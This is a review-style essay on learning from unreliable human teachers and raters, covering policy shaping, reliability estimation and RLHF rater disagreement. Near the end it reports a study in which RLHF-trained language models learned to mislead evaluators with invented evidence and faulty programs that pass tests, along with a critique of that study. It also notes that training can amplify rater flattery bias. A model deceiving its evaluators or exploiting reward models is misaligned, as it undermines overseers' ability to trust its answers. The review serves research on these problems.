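With $D=2$ net approvals and a teacher reliability of $C=0.95$, the probability that the action is right is 0.997. If the true reliability is 0.6, the probability is only 0.69. A learner that assumes 0.95 therefore estimates about a 1 in 360 chance of being wrong when the true chance is nearly 1 in 3. A teacher with a reliability of 0.6 would have to give 15 net approvals to justify that much confidence.

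Advise multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the learner's own estimate of how likely each action is to be best. Suppose the learner's estimate is 70% for going right and 30% for going left, and the teacher has given two net approvals to going left. The combined probability that left is best is 99% if the learner assumes $C=0.95$, but only 49% if it assumes $C=0.6$.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, methods that turned feedback into a reward or a bonus sometimes did much worse than a learner with no teacher. Advise, which was given the correct $C$, always did about as well as that learner or better. It still helped in a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, where the other methods had almost no effect because their settings suited the smaller game. The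 correct $C$ depends on the teacher, so it doesn't change with the size of the game.

They then gave Advise the wrong $C$ for a teacher who was right 80% of the time. With an assumed $C$ of 0.55, the learner did barely better than one without a teacher. With an assumed $C$ of 1, it learned faster than with the true value, probably because the teacher commented on half of all actions and the majority of its answers were soon correct. But overconfidence is risky when feedback is rare. At $C=1$, a single mistaken "wrong" gives a good action a probability of zero, and if the learner never tries that action again, it gets no more feedback on it.

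### Twenty-six people and a flawless program

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers assumed $C=0.7$ for everyone. For comparison, a program that always won the game judged the same moves. These are the average scores over 1,000 games of learning:

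| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better because they approved of several ways of winning, while the program marked a move as wrong whenever it would have played differently. The program was perfectly consistent, but it was less reliable than its winning record would suggest.

People gave no feedback on 30% of moves. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. That may be partly because the moves in the videos were better than random, so approving every one would also have helped.

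Cederborg and colleagues also note that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The formula doesn't allow for this. With five approvals from a teacher with $C=0.7$, it gives a probability of 98.6%, but if the person is repeating one judgement, the correct figure is 70%.

### The same assumption in preference comparisons

For preference comparisons, the standard description of a fallible teacher is the Boltzmann model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the setting $\beta$ from Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers. If $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the two options, the teacher picks the better one with probability

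$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C}{1-C}=e^{\beta\Delta}$$

A teacher with a constant $C$ is therefore a Boltzmann teacher who finds every question equally hard. To work out values from a teacher's choices, the learner has to know $\beta$. For example, if a teacher prefers one behaviour to another 73% of the time, the gap in value between them is 1 when $\beta=1$ but 4 when $\beta=0.25$.

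Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons show only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. When $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can't infer the size of those differences either. The size matters when the learner adds the inferred reward to a task reward or combines teachers with different values of $\beta$, but hardly matters if the learner only needs to rank behaviours using one teacher's answers.

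*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which each answer has its own average reward and its own spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences the same. Asking how often each answer beats each of two fixed standards removes this ambiguity. If an answer exceeds a standard of 0 about 84% of the time and a standard of 1 half the time, its average and spread must both be 1.

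### Estimating reliability during training

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise so that the learner estimates each teacher's $C$ as it trains. Calculating $C$ requires an estimate of which actions are right, which itself depends on $C$. They therefore used expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between the two estimates.

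The learner starts with $C=0.5$, at which feedback carries no weight, and uses its own experience to estimate the probability $P_1$ that an action is the best one. It then counts approvals of right actions and disapprovals of wrong ones as correct:

$$C=\frac{P_1h^++(1-P_1)h^-}{h^++h^-}$$

With this new $C$, the learner recalculates $P_1$ from both the feedback and its own experience, and repeats the process until the numbers settle.

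Suppose there are two actions, and a teacher has approved of one of them eight times and disapproved twice. If the learner's experience makes it 90% sure that this action is best, its first estimate of $C$ is 0.74 and its final one is 0.8. If the learner is only 60% sure, the estimate starts at 0.56 but still climbs to 0.8. If the learner is 60% sure that the action is wrong, the same feedback leads to an estimate of 0.2. If it has no opinion, the estimate stays at 0.5.

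A slight preference in the learner's own action values can therefore determine whether a teacher looks good or terrible in a particular state. To reduce this problem, the method averages over many states, giving more weight to those where the teacher has commented often and the learner's action values are large. But large values aren't necessarily accurate, and Yamagata and colleagues say this weighting works only if the values start near zero.

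In a test on Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers whose reliabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the method's estimates all converged to the true values. The learner also did better than one without teachers and one that assumed $C=0.8$ for every teacher. In separate tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner could reverse the less reliable teacher's answers.

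The mostly wrong teachers, whom Yamagata and colleagues call adversarial, behave more like someone who has mixed up the two buttons than someone trying to mislead the learner. A person who wanted to mislead the learner could get a high $C$ by answering honestly in easy states, then lie about the few that matter most. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating $C$ separately for different groups of states, which could help if the groups match the states where the teacher is unreliable.

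### Combining several teachers

If five teachers answer the same question, each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx0.84$$

If the teachers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each teacher alone. Most groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all the teachers get the same 20% of questions wrong because of a shared misconception, and each is independently right on 87.5% of the rest. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, and adding more teachers could not raise that above 80%.

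A simple majority also wastes good teachers. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the learner would do better to listen only to the best teacher. The method of Yamagata and colleagues gives each answer a weight of

$$\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

which is 2.2 for the best teacher and 0.41 for each of the others. The four weaker teachers have a combined weight of 1.6, so they can't outvote the best one. A teacher who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper about preference comparisons from several experts, lists the same three options.

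These weights are correct only if the teachers' errors are independent. If three teachers learned the same mistake from a bad manual, the learner treats it as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Estimating expertise from demonstrations

Yamagata and colleagues' learner can check its teachers against a task reward. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder case where the learner has only recordings, labeled by demonstrator. Its method, ILEED, learns a policy and estimates the demonstrators' expertise at the same time.

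ILEED gives each state $s$ a list of numbers $f(s)$ for the skills it requires and each demonstrator $i$ a matching list $\omega_i$ for how good they are at those skills. Expertise is a number between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

When there is a fixed set $\mathcal A$ of possible actions, ILEED assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise chooses at random:

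$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|}$$

For continuous movements, lower expertise means more scatter around the best movement. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four actions, and two demonstrators with expertise of 0.8 and 0.2 choose the best action 85% and 40% of the time. Behaviour cloning on equal amounts of data from both learns to choose it 62.5% of the time. ILEED can treat the other choices as noise and learn to choose the best action every time.

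Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic's nut task, using the same six operators whose recordings Mandlekar and colleagues had graded. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Operators | BC-RNN | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39 | 47 |
| Okay | 45 | 53 |
| Better | 66 | 73 |
| Worse and okay | 55 | 59 |
| Worse and better | 73 | 77 |
| Okay and better | 74 | 77 |
| All six | 78 | 78 |

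ILEED did at least as well every time, with an average gain of about 5 points. It gained 7 or 8 points within a single grade, 3 or 4 with two grades and nothing with all six operators. If the gains came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, they should have been largest when the grades were mixed. Differences within a grade may matter more than the grades suggest, or some of the gain may come from another part of the method. Each score is also an average of only three runs.

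In the nut task, ILEED gave each operator one expertise value for all states, because letting the value vary by state hadn't helped. Varying it did help in a simulated test with three tasks in a row and three demonstrators, each expert at a different task. When the demonstrators acted almost at random outside their own task, the best of them scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70. When all three were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

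ILEED also estimated the skill of chess players from their king-and-pawn endgames. Beliaev and colleagues divided the players into five groups by rating, and ILEED put the groups in the right order without access to the ratings. Its estimates ranged from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups had almost the same estimate.

Even in ILEED's own model, demonstrations from one state may not reveal how expert the demonstrators are. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and every demonstrator goes left 80% of the time. They might be following the best policy exactly, or the best policy might be to always go left and their expertise might be only 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can tell such explanations apart under certain conditions, because a demonstrator's expertise in one state limits what it can be in related states. The learner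 must know which skills each state requires, and every demonstrator must sometimes visit every state.

More demonstrators make those conditions easier to satisfy. Pan and colleagues also estimated expertise from unlabelled recordings. When a simulated four-legged robot learned from demonstrators who all had low expertise, the estimates became less accurate as the number of demonstrators fell.

ILEED assumes that mistakes are random deviations from a best policy that everyone shares. If five operators push a plug in at the same wrong angle and a sixth does it correctly, ILEED would treat the wrong angle as the best action and rate the sixth operator as unskilled. SiLRI, which treats variation in one person's corrections as uncertainty, has a similar weakness with consistent mistakes.

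### A poor teacher or a lone expert?

Suppose four teachers say that a robot should pick up a cup by the rim, and a fifth says it should use the handle. The four may be competent and the fifth a poor teacher, or the four may share a misconception and the fifth may be the expert. The answers are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which case is true from the answers alone.

If the teachers answer many of the same questions, their rates of agreement can help. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the teachers' errors are independent. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if $a_{12}$ is the rate at which teachers 1 and 2 agree,

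$$2a_{12}-1=(2C_1-1)(2C_2-1)$$

One agreement rate can't determine two unknown reliabilities, but a third teacher adds two more equations. Writing $m_{12}$ for $2a_{12}-1$ and similarly for the other pairs gives

$$(2C_1-1)^2=\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

If teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the right-hand side is 0.64. Teacher 1 must therefore be right either 90% or 10% of the time. Replacing every $C$ with $1-C$ fits the data equally well, so to choose between the two, the learner has to assume, for example, that most teachers do better than chance.

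The calculation goes badly wrong when teachers' errors aren't independent. Suppose teacher 1 is right 90% of the time, while teachers 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer. Teacher 1 agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. The formula then gives teachers 2 and 3 a reliability of 100%, and teacher 1, the only good teacher, a reliability of 58%.

Anonymous answers contain even less information. Suppose 60% of answers to a question favour option A. People might have firm but different opinions, each person might be wavering, or many might see no difference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal the overall split but not the mixture of reasons behind it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows that, without information about who answered,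 a broad class of standard statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences differ, however much data they have.

Asking the same people the same question again shows how much of their disagreement persists. If everyone has a firm opinion, they all repeat their first answer, whereas only 52% do if everyone independently picks A 60% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeating questions and letting people abstain are together enough to distinguish the three explanations, though they tested this only on synthetic data. Repeating a question doesn't show who is right, because someone with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer twice.

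A learner needs outcomes or known answers to find out which teachers are right. Suppose all but one of a robot's teachers tell it to grip a cup by the rim. If the robot tries both grips and the cup slips only when held by the rim, it should raise its estimate of the lone teacher's reliability. Questions with known answers can test teachers without a trial, but they have to resemble the questions that matter. A teacher who does well on easy cases may still be unreliable on hard ones, and a developer can't write a good test of hard cases without already having an expert.

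A learner can also use outcomes to detect that a skilled teacher is pursuing a different goal. For example, a learner that has to carry eggs should copy a careful driver rather than an equally skilled fast one. In *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020) infer a reward function from each demonstrator's recordings, which include rewards, and another from the learner's own results. The learner then practises more on recordings whose reward function is closer to its own. It is also more cautious about demonstrators whose goals are still uncertain.

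### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that knows something about its teachers can choose which one to ask each question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) does this for teachers with known values of $\beta$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the teacher together, and lets $\beta$ vary by topic, so a chemist can be reliable about chemistry but not about law. Like the earlier paper, it focuses on the case where the learner already knows these values.

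*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also lets the learner choose when to ask. At each step, the learner either acts, which earns a reward it can't see, or asks a teacher to compare two outcomes, which takes time and may cost money. The paper's algorithm, ATS, tracks how likely each possible set of values is, simulates future steps and picks the option with the highest expected total reward.

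The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to ask. In one paper's main example, a system recommends one of three conferences to a student who finds applied papers most relevant, then benchmark papers, then theory papers. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. If applied papers are worth 8, the system should recommend a conference with 80% applied papers and 20% theory. If they are worth 6, a conference with 20% applied papers and 80% benchmark papers is better. A nearly perfect teacher always prefers applied papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so the system can't learn from their answers how much more applied papers are worth. A less accurate teacher, with $\beta=0.5$, prefers applied papers 82% of the time if the difference is 3 and 62% if it is 1, and a few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell which case is true.

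In 20 versions of this task, ATS earned more than methods that asked questions at random for a fixed period and then stopped, and more than a version of itself that could choose when to ask but not whom. However, the three simulated teachers had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The second is almost as random as the first, since even with a gap of 7 it picks the better type of paper only 52% of the time. The fixed-period methods always used the second teacher, and the version of ATS that couldn't choose a teacher got one of the first two about two-thirds of the time. ATS's lead could be much smaller among ordinary people with more similar skills.

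Freedman and colleagues also estimate $\beta$ by showing every teacher the same pair of options. If one teacher picks the better option 90% of the time and another 60%, the first has a $\beta$ about 5.4 times as large. This calculation requires knowing which option is better, and it gives only relative values of $\beta$ unless how much better is also known. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to tell these two teachers apart, but too large to distinguish a teacher at 0.8 from one at 1.

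*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines choosing when to ask for feedback with estimating teachers' reliability during training. Its learner asks in states where its policy is least certain, because an answer there can change its behaviour most. But the learner can't yet check whether that answer is right, so it gains little evidence about the teacher. Answers in states the learner already handles well are better evidence of reliability but change its behaviour less, so a learner with unfamiliar teachers presumably needs some of both.

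Choosing teachers by estimated reliability can also make an early mistake permanent. If a learner stops asking someone after a few answers that seemed wrong but were right, it gets no further evidence to correct its estimate of them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups of people less often, for example because of their education or cultural background. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

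## Does the rater's skill matter when people judge language models?

When people compare answers written by a language model, differences in skill between trained raters seem to matter less than the mistakes that most raters share. Training exaggerates whatever the raters prefer on balance, even a slight preference for the wrong answer. The risk is greatest when raters can't check the answers.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

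The usual method for training language models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how RLHF was used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of its answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings to score any answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores.

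In this set-up the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the attempt ends as soon as the reward arrives. The language model therefore can't collect praise by repeating a loop of actions, as the simulated dogs could. But it also receives no separate reward based on whether an answer was true or useful, so the raters' judgments can't be checked against one.

A rater's errors can enter through the example answers or the rankings. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so misjudging one answer can spoil up to eight of them. The reinforcement learning can then magnify the error. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the language model before this last stage. Training maximises

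$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\tau\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may drift far enough to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

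Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, and raters choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used a penalty weight $\tau$ of 0.05 in its main runs. At that weight, a fully trained model favours the flattering answer by $e^{0.2/0.05}\approx55$ to 1, or 98% of the time.

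Training amplifies correct preferences in the same way, which is why the method works. If careless rating reduces the majority for the better answer from 70% to 60%, the fully trained model still gives that answer almost every time. A small bias that most raters share is more dangerous, because it can determine which of two closely rated answers the model learns to give.

Flattery is a well-documented example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower the answers' true quality.

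### How often raters agree

Early agreement rates were modest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired raters picked the same summary 38% of the time, though they were choosing from several. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose between two summaries, the raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. On summaries from one of the models, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the raters 77%. The InstructGPT raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

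If every pair of summaries has one right answer, and two equally good raters make independent errors, 72% agreement means that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such raters would then agree with an equally reliable researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. But the figures would be the same if 83% of people simply preferred one summary in each pair.

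The same study tested whether removing weaker raters helps. Leaving out raters who agreed less often with others did not improve the reward model, and leaving out choices that raters were less confident about made it worse. However, the researchers had hired only people who passed a test and later dismissed the lowest performers, so this comparison covers a narrow range of skill. Removing a rater also removes data, and the rater's random errors might have averaged out anyway.

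Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on which raters it learns from. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned was common to the whole team. This test can't detect a mistake that all five groups share.

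In later work, agreement between raters varies widely with the question they answer. *RMB* (2024) reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. In *HREF* (2024), every rater had a degree and had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly, yet average agreement on the real comparisons was 67%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people who checked answers against one specific rule at a time agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

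Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers the related task of sorting texts into categories, experts agreed on 93% of the texts on which language models agreed, but only 60% of those on which the models disagreed. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts' ratings of emotional-support replies had a kappa of 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 for a quality called "Endorse".

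Two other studies found even lower agreement, partly because of their rating scales. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labelled 90 scientific items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.17. The paper proposes using fewer labels, each with conditions that a rater can check. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts scored a model's business advice, and the correlation between two experts' scores averaged 0.158. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate.

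### Why raters disagree

Suppose a user asks whether they can safely drink alcohol with a certain medicine. One answer is that a glass of wine is fine, and the other is that they shouldn't drink at all. A rater may choose the wrong answer because they don't know the medicine. They may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. Or they may know the facts and still think that a model should always give the cautious answer.

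These three cases call for different responses, but averaging the raters' choices treats them alike. If the rater doesn't know the medicine, a pharmacist or time to consult a reference would help. If the rater wavers, the developer can ask again, ask more clearly or give the choice less weight. A rater who values caution hasn't made a mistake, so the developer has to decide whose values to follow or build a model that can adapt to different users.

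Who counts as a skilled rater also depends on why the developer wants the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for raters' judgements, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the developer's own standards to more cases, so it makes sense to drop people who disagree with the developer. Under evidence, their judgements help establish some fact, and variety can be useful. The paper's example is a 2022 study at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues, who did not filter raters by agreement and relied partly on the "wisdom of the crowd". Under authority, raters' preferences count because the decision is partly theirs, so removing a dissenter is like discarding a vote.

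Developers can partly separate the causes of disagreement by repeating a question, letting raters talk or checking the facts. When Stiennon and his colleagues discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. People rarely change their values in a short conversation, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from details someone had missed. Some of the researchers may also have deferred to a colleague.

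Repeating questions to the same rater doesn't reveal whether raters interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though a clearer definition would remove it.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) tests detailed written definitions by having language models use them to rate conversations. Three models all agreed more often than three people did in all three categories of harm. The paper identifies two systematic errors by the human raters in the 91 conversations where the human and model majorities disagreed about the user's intent. Agreement among models is still weak evidence that they are right.

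Pairs where everyone agrees tend to be the easy ones, and *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a model may learn only superficial lessons if it is trained on them alone to avoid the problem.

### Different scores from the same person

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent individual raters were in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. They counted a person's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

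In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rate models' answers, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The PRISM figures may contain a mistake, because the paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with four-fifths of them differing by less than 15 points.

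In 44 cases, a person in PRISM gave the same answer two scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but had to enter a number. They thought another 32% were preferences people had constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The other five cases were four apparent misreadings and one genuine but unsettled opinion.

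The researchers suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and asking better questions where people construct their preferences. A score might also depend on the answers the rater has just read. Ramesh and colleagues found contrast effects of this kind with Atari videos.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs of requests, although up to 100 people rated each pair.

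The less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Some of that may have little to do with the quality of the raters. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high scores. Removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close votes, and a reversed verdict isn't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' earlier failure to improve one by dropping raters doesn't answer that question, because they selected raters for agreeing with others, and a rater can be perfectly self-consistent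 while disagreeing with everyone else.

Inconsistent raters were also hard to identify in advance. Demographics, political views, psychological measures and behaviour during the task together explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

A rater's judgement could also shift for days or weeks at a time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained stress, for instance from labelling disturbing content, may start to prefer different answers. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 45% of the time, strained raters do so 70% of the time, and strained raters supply 30% of the comparisons. The soothing answer then wins

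$$0.7\times0.45+0.3\times0.70=52.5\%$$

of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher, even though rested raters would not.

Their paper offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions and an audit protocol, but no measurements showing that such shifts occur. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation, and there is less about people who compare answers. Stiennon and colleagues ran a simple check for drift by repeatedly asking raters to compare one model's summaries with human-written ones, and the share preferring each kind stayed roughly constant. But comparing summaries is presumably less distressing than reviewing violent material.

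### Does weighting raters improve the trained model?

Most of these results concern labels or reward models, but *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measured the language model after training. Its method, RGPO, estimates reliability and correct answers together, much like the method of Yamagata and colleagues, but uses only the raters' choices. It drops comparisons that look like ties and gives more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

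They tested it with three training algorithms, two datasets and two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the algorithms, DPO, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The scores below are for Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Each score is the percentage of answers that an automatic judge preferred to those of an older model.

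| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without the least confident choices | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without the weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Much of the gain came from how RGPO infers which answer is better. It treated 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for an ordinary vote. The weights added less, probably because they vary little. A comparison on which five equally reliable raters agree counts only about 1.7 times as much as one that splits them three to two.

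Across all the algorithms, datasets and models, RGPO beat ordinary training on 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, and did slightly worse on the other four. Its largest gains were with SimPO, an algorithm that sometimes made the model worse. On the other dataset, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama 3's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1. With RGPO, it fell only to 26.1.

The gains are encouraging, but they don't show how much raters' expertise matters. Like other methods that rely on answers alone, RGPO can misidentify a lone expert as a poor rater. An automatic judge's preferences may also overlap with the raters'. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on experts' comparisons and another on ordinary raters'. MultiPref includes comparisons from both groups, but Huang and colleagues trained on them together. *REALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning,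 the imitation stage, by estimating each person's expertise while the model trains on their labels.

### When raters can't check the answer

Weighting raters doesn't help if the same wrong answer convinces all of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

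For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model, based on the choices of visitors to a public website, and another against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

They then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who were experienced programmers had ten minutes. These time limits applied to the final evaluation, not to the rewards used in training. All figures are percentages, except the rise in approval, which is in percentage points.

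| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training the models led people to approve more of their answers but barely improved the models' accuracy. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly more time on them after the models were trained and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues did not compare people of different ability, so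 the study doesn't show whether more skilled evaluators would have noticed the errors.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the language model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. In the programming task, the software had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

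When Chandna and colleagues gave both the language model and the general reward model the passages, accuracy now rose along with the scores during training, from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and made other changes. With those changes but the text still cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounted for most of the difference.

Wen and colleagues had told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. This is true of some rating work, but a reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case. The original result is therefore better evidence about judges with no means of checking than about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed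 systems trained on users' feedback.

They corrected only one of the three set-ups. Their result shows that a language model can learn to be accurate when both it and its judge have the evidence. But they did not repeat the evaluation with people, so the result doesn't show how often people with three minutes to read a long passage would still approve of the remaining wrong answers.

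## Can people be trained or chosen to teach better?

Novices can learn to teach a simple robot better in a single session if someone shows them how their examples differ from the ideal ones. It's less clear how long the improvement lasts, or whether it carries over to more complicated robots. Developers can also change how the teaching is set up, for example by having the learning algorithm select the demonstrations it needs. Choosing good teachers in advance is harder, because the available tests predict teaching results only weakly.

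### Working backwards from the learner

To coach a teacher, a developer has to know what good teaching would be for a particular learner. Machine teaching works this out by reversing the usual problem. Ordinary machine learning starts with data and finds the learner's parameters $\theta$. Machine teaching starts with the parameters the learner should end up with, $\theta^*$, and looks for a small dataset $D$ from which the learning algorithm $\mathcal A$ would find them:

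$$\min_{D}\ \lVert \mathcal A(D)-\theta^*\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D|\le n$$

*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021) used machine teaching to coach people on a skill whose correct parameters, $\theta^*$, were already known. Anyone who knows $\theta^*$ can copy it into the robot, so the researchers hoped the coaching would help people teach other skills better.

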